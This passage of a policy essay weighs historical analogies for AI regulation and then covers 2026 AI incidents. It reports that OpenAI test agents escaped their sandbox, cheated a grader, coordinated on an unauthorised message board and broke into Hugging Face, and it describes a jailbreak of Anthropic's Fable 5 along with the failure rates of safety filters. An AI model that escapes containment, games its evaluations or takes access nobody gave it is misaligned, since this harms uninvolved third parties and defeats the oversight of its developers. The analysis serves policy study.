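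Researchers could test whether the race metaphor affects people's policy views by randomly assigning them to read about AI companies in a race, a neutral description of the same companies, or a different comparison, and then asking which laws they favour. Steen and colleagues' experience suggests that the neutral version matters most. Without it, researchers could mistake the effect of reading about AI for the effect of the metaphor.

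### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

A student who reads one paragraph is in a different position from an official who has thought about a past war for fifteen years. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used meeting records, memos and interviews to work out how President Johnson's advisers reasoned about Vietnam in 1965.

Khong argues that decision-makers use analogies to define a situation, judge what is at stake and find a remedy. They also use them to assess how likely the remedy is to succeed, whether it is morally right and what could go wrong. Johnson's team used the Korean War in all these ways. The comparison made Vietnam look like an invasion of a non-communist South by a communist North, which American troops could stop, as they had in Korea. It also suggested that China might intervene, as it had in Korea when American forces advanced towards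 its border.

The comparison with Munich made the stakes seem higher but gave less practical guidance. At a meeting in July 1965, Henry Cabot Lodge, soon to return to Saigon as ambassador, asked his colleagues whether they couldn't see the similarity to the West's inaction in the 1930s. George Ball, the under secretary of state, pointed to France's decisive defeat in 1954 at Dien Bien Phu, its base in Vietnam. He wanted a way out because he expected the Americans to get stuck as the French had.

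Ball also attacked the Korean comparison. In a long memo of October 1964 he pointed out that in Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate and a stable government to defend, and that the enemy had come openly across a border, whereas South Vietnam had a succession of weak governments and a rebellion inside the country. These differences matter to the determining relation because they bear on why the defence of South Korea had succeeded. The other advisers did not change their minds. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered with a memo arguing that the United States was not in France's position, and stressed that France had been fighting a colonial war without firm support at home.

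Many historians and political scientists doubt that analogies like these influence decisions. They think leaders decide first, for strategic or domestic reasons, and then choose whichever historical example will help them win support for the decision. Speeches cannot settle the question, because a leader who believed the analogy would give the same speech as one who used it only to persuade others.

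Khong replies that the officials used the same analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade. This is only limited support, since they still had each other to persuade. His better evidence is the way they chose to intervene. The general aim of containing communism can explain why the United States intervened, but not why the advisers chose to increase the bombing gradually when they had other options, including much heavier bombing, or why they chose in July to send ground troops without calling up the reserves. Khong argues that someone thinking of Korea would make these choices, because they aimed to save the South without bringing in China. Officials who used the analogy only to sell the war would not have needed to limit the war to fit it.

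Khong's argument is good but not conclusive. China borders Vietnam, so a cautious president in 1965 might have worried about Chinese troops even if the Korean War had never happened. Khong studied far more consequential decisions than the trivial ones in the experiments, but his study could not isolate the cause, as the experiments can.

### Four errors

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard to check their analogies, collected many examples of governments misled by history. Four errors matter most when people compare AI policy with earlier technology fights.

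Matching on surface features means choosing a past case because it looks like the present one, without checking what caused its outcome. In early 1968 North Vietnamese troops surrounded an American base at Khe Sanh, and President Johnson feared another Dien Bien Phu, a siege the French had lost. Both bases were remote and surrounded by hills, and the same Vietnamese commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, was directing the war. But Dien Bien Phu fell because Giap's artillery closed the airstrip and France had too few aircraft to supply the garrison by parachute. The Americans had enough aircraft to supply Khe Sanh and bomb the besiegers heavily, and the base held.

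People also take the winner's story as the lesson. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's circle said he had stood firm until the Soviet Union backed down. But Kennedy had also privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Only a small group knew, which did not include Vice-President Johnson, and Kennedy's aides kept quiet about the promise for years. Anyone who learned from the public version would have concluded that firmness was enough. Winners can mislead without hiding anything, because they naturally credit their own arguments and effort more than luck or a change in the market. Knowing how a fight ended also makes that ending seem more likely than it did at the time.

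A third error is remembering only the controls that failed. People who think bans are futile bring up American Prohibition. They rarely mention the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Smugglers ran a busy trade in those chemicals in the 1990s, but the phase-out worked because the ozone layer could recover even if some shipments got through. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call "availability", and a control that works produces few memorable examples. Even Prohibition reduced drinking more than people remember. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70% of that level.

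People who carry over the villains and remedies of an old fight treat someone in the new dispute as the old enemy, then choose whatever would have stopped that enemy. In 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, saw him as another Mussolini, and the lesson of the 1930s was to stop such men early and by force. Nasser had kept ships moving through the canal until Britain and France attacked. Egypt then sank ships to block it, and American financial pressure soon forced the British to withdraw.

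### How careers and institutions keep a frame alive

Eden had resigned as foreign secretary in 1938 over concessions to Mussolini. The decision made his reputation, and by 1956 he would have found it hard to treat a dictator's demands as negotiable. Khong's officials also argued from conflicts they had seen up close. Dean Rusk, who argued from Korea, had run Far Eastern affairs at the State Department during the Korean War. Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government in the 1950s and had watched its war in Vietnam go wrong.

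People's careers give them both a way to frame new disputes and reasons to keep it. Someone who has spent twenty years on a dispute has expertise, friends and a public position that are worth more if the next dispute is of the same kind. Muffett's career began while universities were copying Unix, and forty years later he was still arguing from that example.

Institutions can keep a lesson after the people who learned it have left. Many of the young American officers who served in Vietnam were generals by the 1980s, and they wanted no more wars with vague aims and little public support. In 1984 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, turned that view into a list of conditions for sending troops into combat. Colin Powell, who had served twice in Vietnam, worked for Weinberger at the time and later promoted similar conditions as the country's most senior officer. Officers who were children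 during the war could then learn its lesson as a set of rules, without having to ask whether the next conflict resembled Vietnam.

Organisations that win a campaign also tend to look for another. The American charity now called the March of Dimes started in 1938 to fight polio. After a vaccine arrived in 1955, it still had its volunteers and fundraising, so it took up birth defects. A charity can switch diseases fairly easily because the same fundraising works for both. An advocacy group is more likely to reuse its old argument in the next campaign, since its staff know the old cases, its donors joined because of them, and it hires people who already agree with that argument.

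Such a group may also seek out evidence that confirms what it believes. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's fourth experiment, people who read that crime was a beast were nearly twice as likely to want to look into policing and prisons. The researchers suggested that a metaphor's influence could build up over time as people keep seeking information that fits it. That is a guess from one experiment with 178 people, but the habit is familiar. An organisation that expects governments to abuse their powers will keep careful records of abuses, but may not record the powers that governments used well.

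A frame that comes from someone's own career can still be right. Ball drew his analogy from his career, as Rusk did, and correctly predicted how the war would go.

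## The features of AI risk that a comparison has to match

Ball's comparison held because the rebellion that had worn down the French was still going on when the Americans took over. Anyone comparing AI with an earlier technology fight also needs to know which conditions to look for, and those depend on the kind of harm.

### Four kinds of harm

Misuse is harm that someone does on purpose with an AI system. Anthropic's model Claude carried out most of the operations in a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that came to light in November 2025, but *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, points out that people directed and supervised the work. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. In a loss of control, a system pursues a course that neither its developer nor its users chose, and they cannot easily stop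 it. Diffuse social harm, such as job losses, discrimination and declining trust in the news, builds up from many uses by many people and cannot be traced to a single event.

Accidents and losses of control are easy to confuse because both can happen without anyone intending harm. In an accident the system usually does its job badly, while a system that is out of control may do its job extremely well by means that nobody wanted.

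A comparison can fit one of these harms and fail on another. People who compare AI with nuclear technology usually mean nuclear weapons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nuclear power is the better comparison for accidents. States raced to build weapons, but they did not race to build power stations, because an accident would have hurt people nearby. In many countries, public backlash held the industry back. So someone who says that AI is like nuclear technology could be arguing for worldwide controls or for ordinary safety regulation at home. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis and accept that the weapons comparison may suit it.

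Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction between transport and social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people know which company to blame. Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media feeds.

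The encryption fight is relevant to misuse, since the police feared that criminals would use the software to hide. It is much less relevant to loss of control, because nobody had to consider whether an encryption program might act on its own.

The Federation of American Scientists' briefing book *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) describes AI risks in general as systemic, meaning that they come from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure, whereas governments designed arms control and export rules for discrete technologies and actors. That description fits diffuse social harm, but it doesn't fit the theft of a model's weights, which is about as discrete a problem as the smuggling of a centrifuge.

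### Seven features to check

A comparison doesn't have to match on all seven features in the table, only on the ones that its lesson depends on.

| Feature | What to ask | Answer for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Can anyone with one copy cheaply make another? | Yes, for anyone who has the weights |
| Recall | Can the maker withdraw or repair it after release? | Yes for a hosted model, no for an open-weight one |
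| Scarce inputs | Does making or running it take something that few suppliers sell? | Training a leading model takes many advanced chips; running one takes far fewer |
| Failures needed | How many failures cause serious harm? | Many for scams, perhaps one for an engineered pandemic |
| Defence and repair | Do defenders gain more than attackers, and can they fix the weakness? | Often for software, less often for human bodies and institutions |
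| Generality | How many harmless uses would a restriction affect? | Very many |
| Action | Does the artefact itself choose what to do next? | Yes, when it runs as an agent |

How easily a technology can be copied doesn't determine whether its maker can recall or fix it. A car is hard to copy, and its maker can recall it. A web browser is on billions of devices, but its maker can repair nearly every copy with an automatic update. A downloaded encryption program is easy to copy and impossible to withdraw, and so is an open-weight model.

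Nuclear controls worked as well as they did mainly because the inputs were scarce. In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that those controls were somewhat enforceable because it is hard to build a weapon without enriched uranium. They see no equivalent for AI, since the core techniques are well known. Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to such an input.

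The offence-defence balance is researchers' term for whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that find flaws in other software by feeding it huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, because defenders had better access to the systems under test and could fix the flaws they found. But that advantage took time to develop. When the first internet worms appeared, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

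The balance also depends on how defenders use the time before a dangerous ability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer and notes that many of the defences worth building during it don't involve AI. That matters most where a weakness is hard to repair, as in the human immune system, which nobody can fix in a day the way a company can fix its software.

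The more general a technology is, the more people lose when governments restrict it. Few people have any use for highly enriched uranium, so most lose nothing from restrictions on it. But a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's network for an attacker can also find it for the hospital, so restricting the model could also deprive the hospital of a way to protect itself.

### What a 99% filter is worth

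Suppose a filter on a hosted model stops 99% of harmful requests. Ten thousand scammers try to use the model, and each one who gets through steals $1,000. The filter reduces the total stolen from $10 million to $100,000. This is proportional harm, which grows with the number of failures, so stopping 99% of the attempts prevents 99% of the harm.

Now suppose that 100 people ask the same model for help in starting a pandemic. This is threshold harm, because one or a few failures are enough to cause it. If each attempt has a probability p of getting past the filter, and the n attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

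1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter stops each attempt with 99% probability, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and one may be enough for a catastrophe. To bring that chance down to 1%, the filter would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. In one extreme case, there is a 1% chance that the filter has a flaw that lets all 100 people get help, and otherwise it stops everyone. The chance of at least one success is then only 1%. Attackers can also raise the odds of success by learning from each refusal or posting a working trick online.

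The 99% may also be an average over very different people. If 90 of the 100 are amateurs with no chance of getting through and ten are experts who each have a 10% chance, the filter still stops 99% of attempts on average, but the chance of at least one success is 65%. If one expert is certain to get through and nobody else can, the chance is 100%. So if a developer reports only that a filter stops 99% of attempts, the chance of at least one success could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

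An attacker who gets past the filter must also complete other steps. For a biological attack, Kapoor and Narayanan list three: buying materials, getting access to specialised equipment and applying know-how that people usually learn by practice. If the chance of success at each step is 50%, an attacker who gets past the filter has a one in eight chance of completing the attack. Across 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets past the filter is 63%, but the chance that at least one ends in a completed attack is 12%. If the model also helps with the later steps and raises the chance of success at each to 80%, that 12% rises to 40%.

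| Filter | How the 100 attempts are related | Further steps | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops 99% | Independent | None | 63% |
| Stops 99% | All succeed or all fail | None | 1% |
| Stops 99% on average | Ten experts at 10% each, the rest at zero | None | 65% |
| Stops 99% | Independent | Three, at 50% each | 12% |
| Stops 99% | Independent | Three, at 80% each | 40% |
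| None | Independent | Three, at 50% each | Over 99.9% |

The last row roughly describes people who have removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, if the model knows enough to help them. In this example, neither the filter nor the further steps would be enough alone. The inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many people would seriously try. With ten attempts instead of 100, the 12% falls to about 1%.

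### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs the leading website for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that AI agents had broken into some of its servers. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as running programs, with little or no human direction. The agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It did not yet know whose agents they were.

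To find out what had happened, Hugging Face's staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading hosted models, but their requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending any credentials outside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

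On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release could exploit software flaws. The research model did most of what followed. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and had put the models in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and searched for the answers to the test. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers, and entered its servers between 11 and 13 July.

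OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several causes of the attack. Training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised without permission. Some agents also took on goals from other agents' messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to looking for a solution.

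In many cases the agents already had the right answer. But they had read that the test also checked how a model reached its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, hoping to get their cheating past that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined about 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents tried hard to fool the automatic grader but rarely seemed to try to deceive people. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

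In that report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of circumstances. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that customers get could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same test. That reduction is reassuring, but it helps less when agents share what they find, because then only one has to succeed. Greenblatt reports that within hours of one agent's discovery, hundreds of others were using it to get data from Hugging Face.

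OpenAI then deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it, which it could do because it had the weights. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon, and nobody could deactivate every copy of an open-source model.

People quickly fitted the incident into arguments they were already having. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, cited the break-in as an example of what the Act was for. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools, because hosted models had failed Hugging Face when it needed them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. The programmer Simon Willison, who unlike Nvidia does not sell chips, also wrote in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging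 Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) that the case showed how unequal access to models hurts security.

These readings are compatible because they concern different harms. The politicians were worried about loss of control, while Nvidia and Willison were worried that safeguards against misuse leave defenders worse off than attackers. A kill switch might have stopped OpenAI's agents sooner, but it would not have helped Hugging Face read its logs. The investigators got help from an open-weight model, which could not have kept the agents inside their test.

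*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, puts more of the blame on the humans. OpenAI's account gives this view some support. One OpenAI team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. In June, responders traced suspicious activity to the same test but advised that nobody needed to stop it.

### Whether any earlier fight involved an artefact that acts

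The fights over encryption, open-source software and copy protection were about programs that did what someone had written them to do. An encryption program scrambles whatever its user gives it, and copy protection on a film checks for a licence. A nuclear weapon is far more dangerous than any program of that era, but it does not look for targets.

Social media is the closest of the five comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor count the algorithms that choose what appears in a feed as a kind of AI. Engineers give such an algorithm a goal, such as keeping people watching, and it learns which posts achieve that goal, so no person chooses each post. But the algorithm can only choose what to show next. It can't pursue its goal in other ways, such as by breaking into another company's servers.

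Computer worms, which are not part of the five fights, do spread from machine to machine without anyone directing each step. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released one that copied itself much faster than he had intended and clogged thousands of computers. But Morris had written its methods of attack himself, whereas OpenAI's agents found flaws they had not been told about and attacked a company nobody had named. Covino and colleagues call the agents' attack the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party by themselves from start to finish. Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment earlier, but a simulated user had told it to, and it did not then hack anyone.

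So the five fights offer little guidance on a technology that can itself act. Most of their remedies targeted people, who can fear prosecution, lose an export licence or sign a treaty. Such measures can make an AI developer more careful, but they don't deter an AI agent. Technical defences transfer better. Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion as they would have stopped human hackers, by closing the flaws, replacing the credentials and rebuilding the affected machines.

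### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect ordinary defences to work. They use "normal technology" to mean that AI's effects will arrive as fast as people and organisations change, that humans will stay in control, and that familiar kinds of regulation can deal with most of the risks. They don't mean that AI is unimportant.

Some writers call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was speculative in the same way. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because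 no measurement could show that it is zero.

Their main reason for doubt is that a system has to earn trust before anyone gives it power. They imagine a robot sent to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

OpenAI's agents did something close to the paperclip theft in Narayanan and Kapoor's example. OpenAI shut the model down and changed its training, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, but only after the break-in, which had begun eight days before OpenAI started to investigate. The model was still in testing, and it took access that nobody had given it. Requiring systems to earn trust step by step gives less protection against a system that can do this. Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected agents trained to pursue a single goal to be "more ineffective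 than they will be dangerous" in open-ended situations, but these agents were both ineffective and dangerous. Still, the damage was limited and conventional security work ended the break-in, so the incident is poor evidence that such a system could cause a catastrophe.

The incident fits their view of misuse better. They had argued in 2025 that safeguards inside a model would always be brittle, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. A persuasive email, for example, could be meant for marketing or for fraud. The safeguards also lacked context when they treated Hugging Face's investigators as attackers.

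Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should rely less on keeping dangerous abilities from spreading and more on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Since open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, they think restrictions can delay the spread by a few months at most, and that longer delays would require ever greater government powers over what people may publish. They would rather fund measures such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders and security testing for hospitals. They support this partly with comparisons to the encryption controls that the US government gave up and the computer worms that better software eventually defeated. The worm comparison is good evidence for resilience against cyberattacks, because defenders can still repair software, but weaker evidence for biological attacks, where resilience depends mostly on making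 the attacker's further steps harder.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects the premise about speed. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks any present judgement about what AI cannot do would then be worthless. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that frontier systems are already "far outside anyone's control", citing the Hugging Face break-in.

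Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the normal-technology position in November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take the prospect of self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first tests, agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and his colleagues still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. If they are right, lawmakers will have time to correct a bad comparison, as they eventually did with encryption, but lawmakers may not have that time if AI Futures Project is right.

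## Encryption export controls and the claim that code cannot be contained

The American controls on encryption began with a comparison to weapons. The government classed encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, because until the 1970s hardly anyone except armies and spies used it. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) describes how encryption spread beyond the military and intelligence agencies once companies networked their computers and academics began studying it. In 1976 the government announced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an encryption method for businesses, and made the design public. The National Security Agency also wanted to restrict the academics' research, but by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that the munitions rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications.

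The rules still applied to products. An American company needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad, while foreign companies could read the published design of DES and build their own versions.

Officials were more willing to license weak encryption. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. For much of the 1990s, the usual limit for exported software was 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 computers. The government later allowed 56-bit keys, of which there are 65,536 times as many. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group,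 built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, without applying for an export licence. It soon spread abroad over the internet. Customs officials spent about three years investigating whether he had illegally exported a munition, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, because the rules did not cover print. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them.

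Two other Americans challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, but the State Department refused permission. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his source code was protected speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but Rozenshtein recounts that the government settled before they could, so the famous ruling has no legal force. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but needed one for the same chapter in electronic form. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that source code was protected, but said that judges also had to consider what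 the code could do.

By then the government was relaxing the controls, partly because American companies were losing sales. President Clinton took encryption off the munitions list in 1996. In January 2000 new rules let companies export most commercial encryption with keys of any length after a single review, and let anyone post source code online after notifying the government.

The export controls did limit the use of strong encryption, although activists remember them as proof that nobody can contain code. Anyone who badly wanted strong encryption could get PGP, but millions of ordinary people outside the United States used 40-bit browsers for years because that was what American companies could ship. Some of that weakness outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

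### The argument people borrow

The argument that people carry over to AI from the encryption fight has four premises: nobody can recall published code; controls burden only people who obey the law; code is speech, so the First Amendment protects it; and wide use of a strong tool makes everyone safer. If all four hold for AI models, controls on them are futile, unconstitutional and harmful.

Few people now state all four together. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) relies on two of them when it calls for dropping ineffective export controls and letting defensive AI tools spread widely.

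The claim that code cannot be recalled once released is plainly true of open-weight models. Whether it is true of hosted models was mostly a theoretical question until June 2026, when the US government used export law to cut off access to two of them.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

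On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

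At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

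David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the administration's side the next day. He said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused, Tom's Hardware reported. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

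Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood the evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that if that was enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model what any defender would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

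Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them, and every model tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. These are the company's own tests, and it had a strong interest in getting its product back. They also address only part of the government's concern, because they measured what this jailbreak had produced, and officials were worried about what a better one might release from a model they considered more dangerous than any other. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block a good deal of harmless work, so that a small breach would expose nothing serious.

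The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June it let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and included their foreign staff and Anthropic's. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

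The claim that nobody can recall released code is false for a hosted model. Anthropic withdrew a product available to hundreds of millions of people less than five hours after receiving a letter. It could do so because customers had only sent prompts and received answers, without receiving a copy of the model. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people around the world would have had three days to copy them.

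A shutdown cannot retrieve answers a model has already given, though, so a rival keeps whatever it has learned from them. That same month Anthropic accused Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs for distillation.

### What counts as an export

Lutnick's authority came from the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter.

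An export usually means sending something abroad, but it can also happen inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, the law treats the design as exported to India. This "deemed export" requires a "release", meaning the colleague actually learns the controlled information. BIS said in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is merely being able to access the technology.

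Users of Fable 5 never see its weights or code, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release of the model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

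Congress and BIS wrote export controls for things that move. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that with a hosted model, only its use crosses a border. A factory in Ohio that makes parts for foreign customers exports the parts, but not the lathe that made them. Similarly, a hosted model's answers go to foreign users while its weights stay where they are. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might have been trying to control.

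| What the control covers | Whom it affects | The difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Users who get past the safeguards | Lutnick's letter named the models, not any kind of answer |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had said that remote use is not an export |

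The government's best argument concerns distillation. If a rival can rebuild part of a model from enough of its answers, giving the rival access amounts to releasing the model slowly. Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to ordinary software. A computer turns the source code that programmers write into object code, which people mostly can't read. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the rules on deemed exports exclude object code anyway. This is a good legal reply, but it is less convincing as policy because a company with 25,000 accounts can automate the extraction.

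Nobody outside the executive branch had much chance to test the theory. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none was required to. Four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick for his legal basis, and whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted could do the same things, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

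### Publishing the weights

Export regulations generally do not apply to software or information already available to the public without restrictions, which leaves an odd gap in the law for open-weight models.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, left out any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown describes the rule as unenforced rather than rescinded. Either way, the government was not enforcing a listed control on weights when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

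Suppose two companies train models that are equally good at breaking into computers. One keeps its model on its own servers, filters requests, watches for misuse and can switch the model off. The other posts the weights for anyone to download. Under the theory behind the June directive, the first company needs a licence for every foreign customer, while the second may need none because it has published its weights.

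The exemption makes some sense. Reddie notes that open-weight models escaped the controls because nobody can practically contain them after publication, so restricting them at that stage would achieve little. But the exemption also lets a company avoid the controls just before it publishes, when they could still work. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

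According to the Harvard Law Review, the exemption for widely distributed software might have covered Fable 5. That argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stronger one, that customers never receive the model when they use it. If they never receive it, Anthropic has not published it by giving them access.

The government could extend export controls to published model weights. It did this for published encryption software in the 1990s, which is why Junger could export his chapter on paper but not on a disk. Under such a rule, a company that wanted to publish weights would have to rely on the First Amendment.

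### Whether weights are speech

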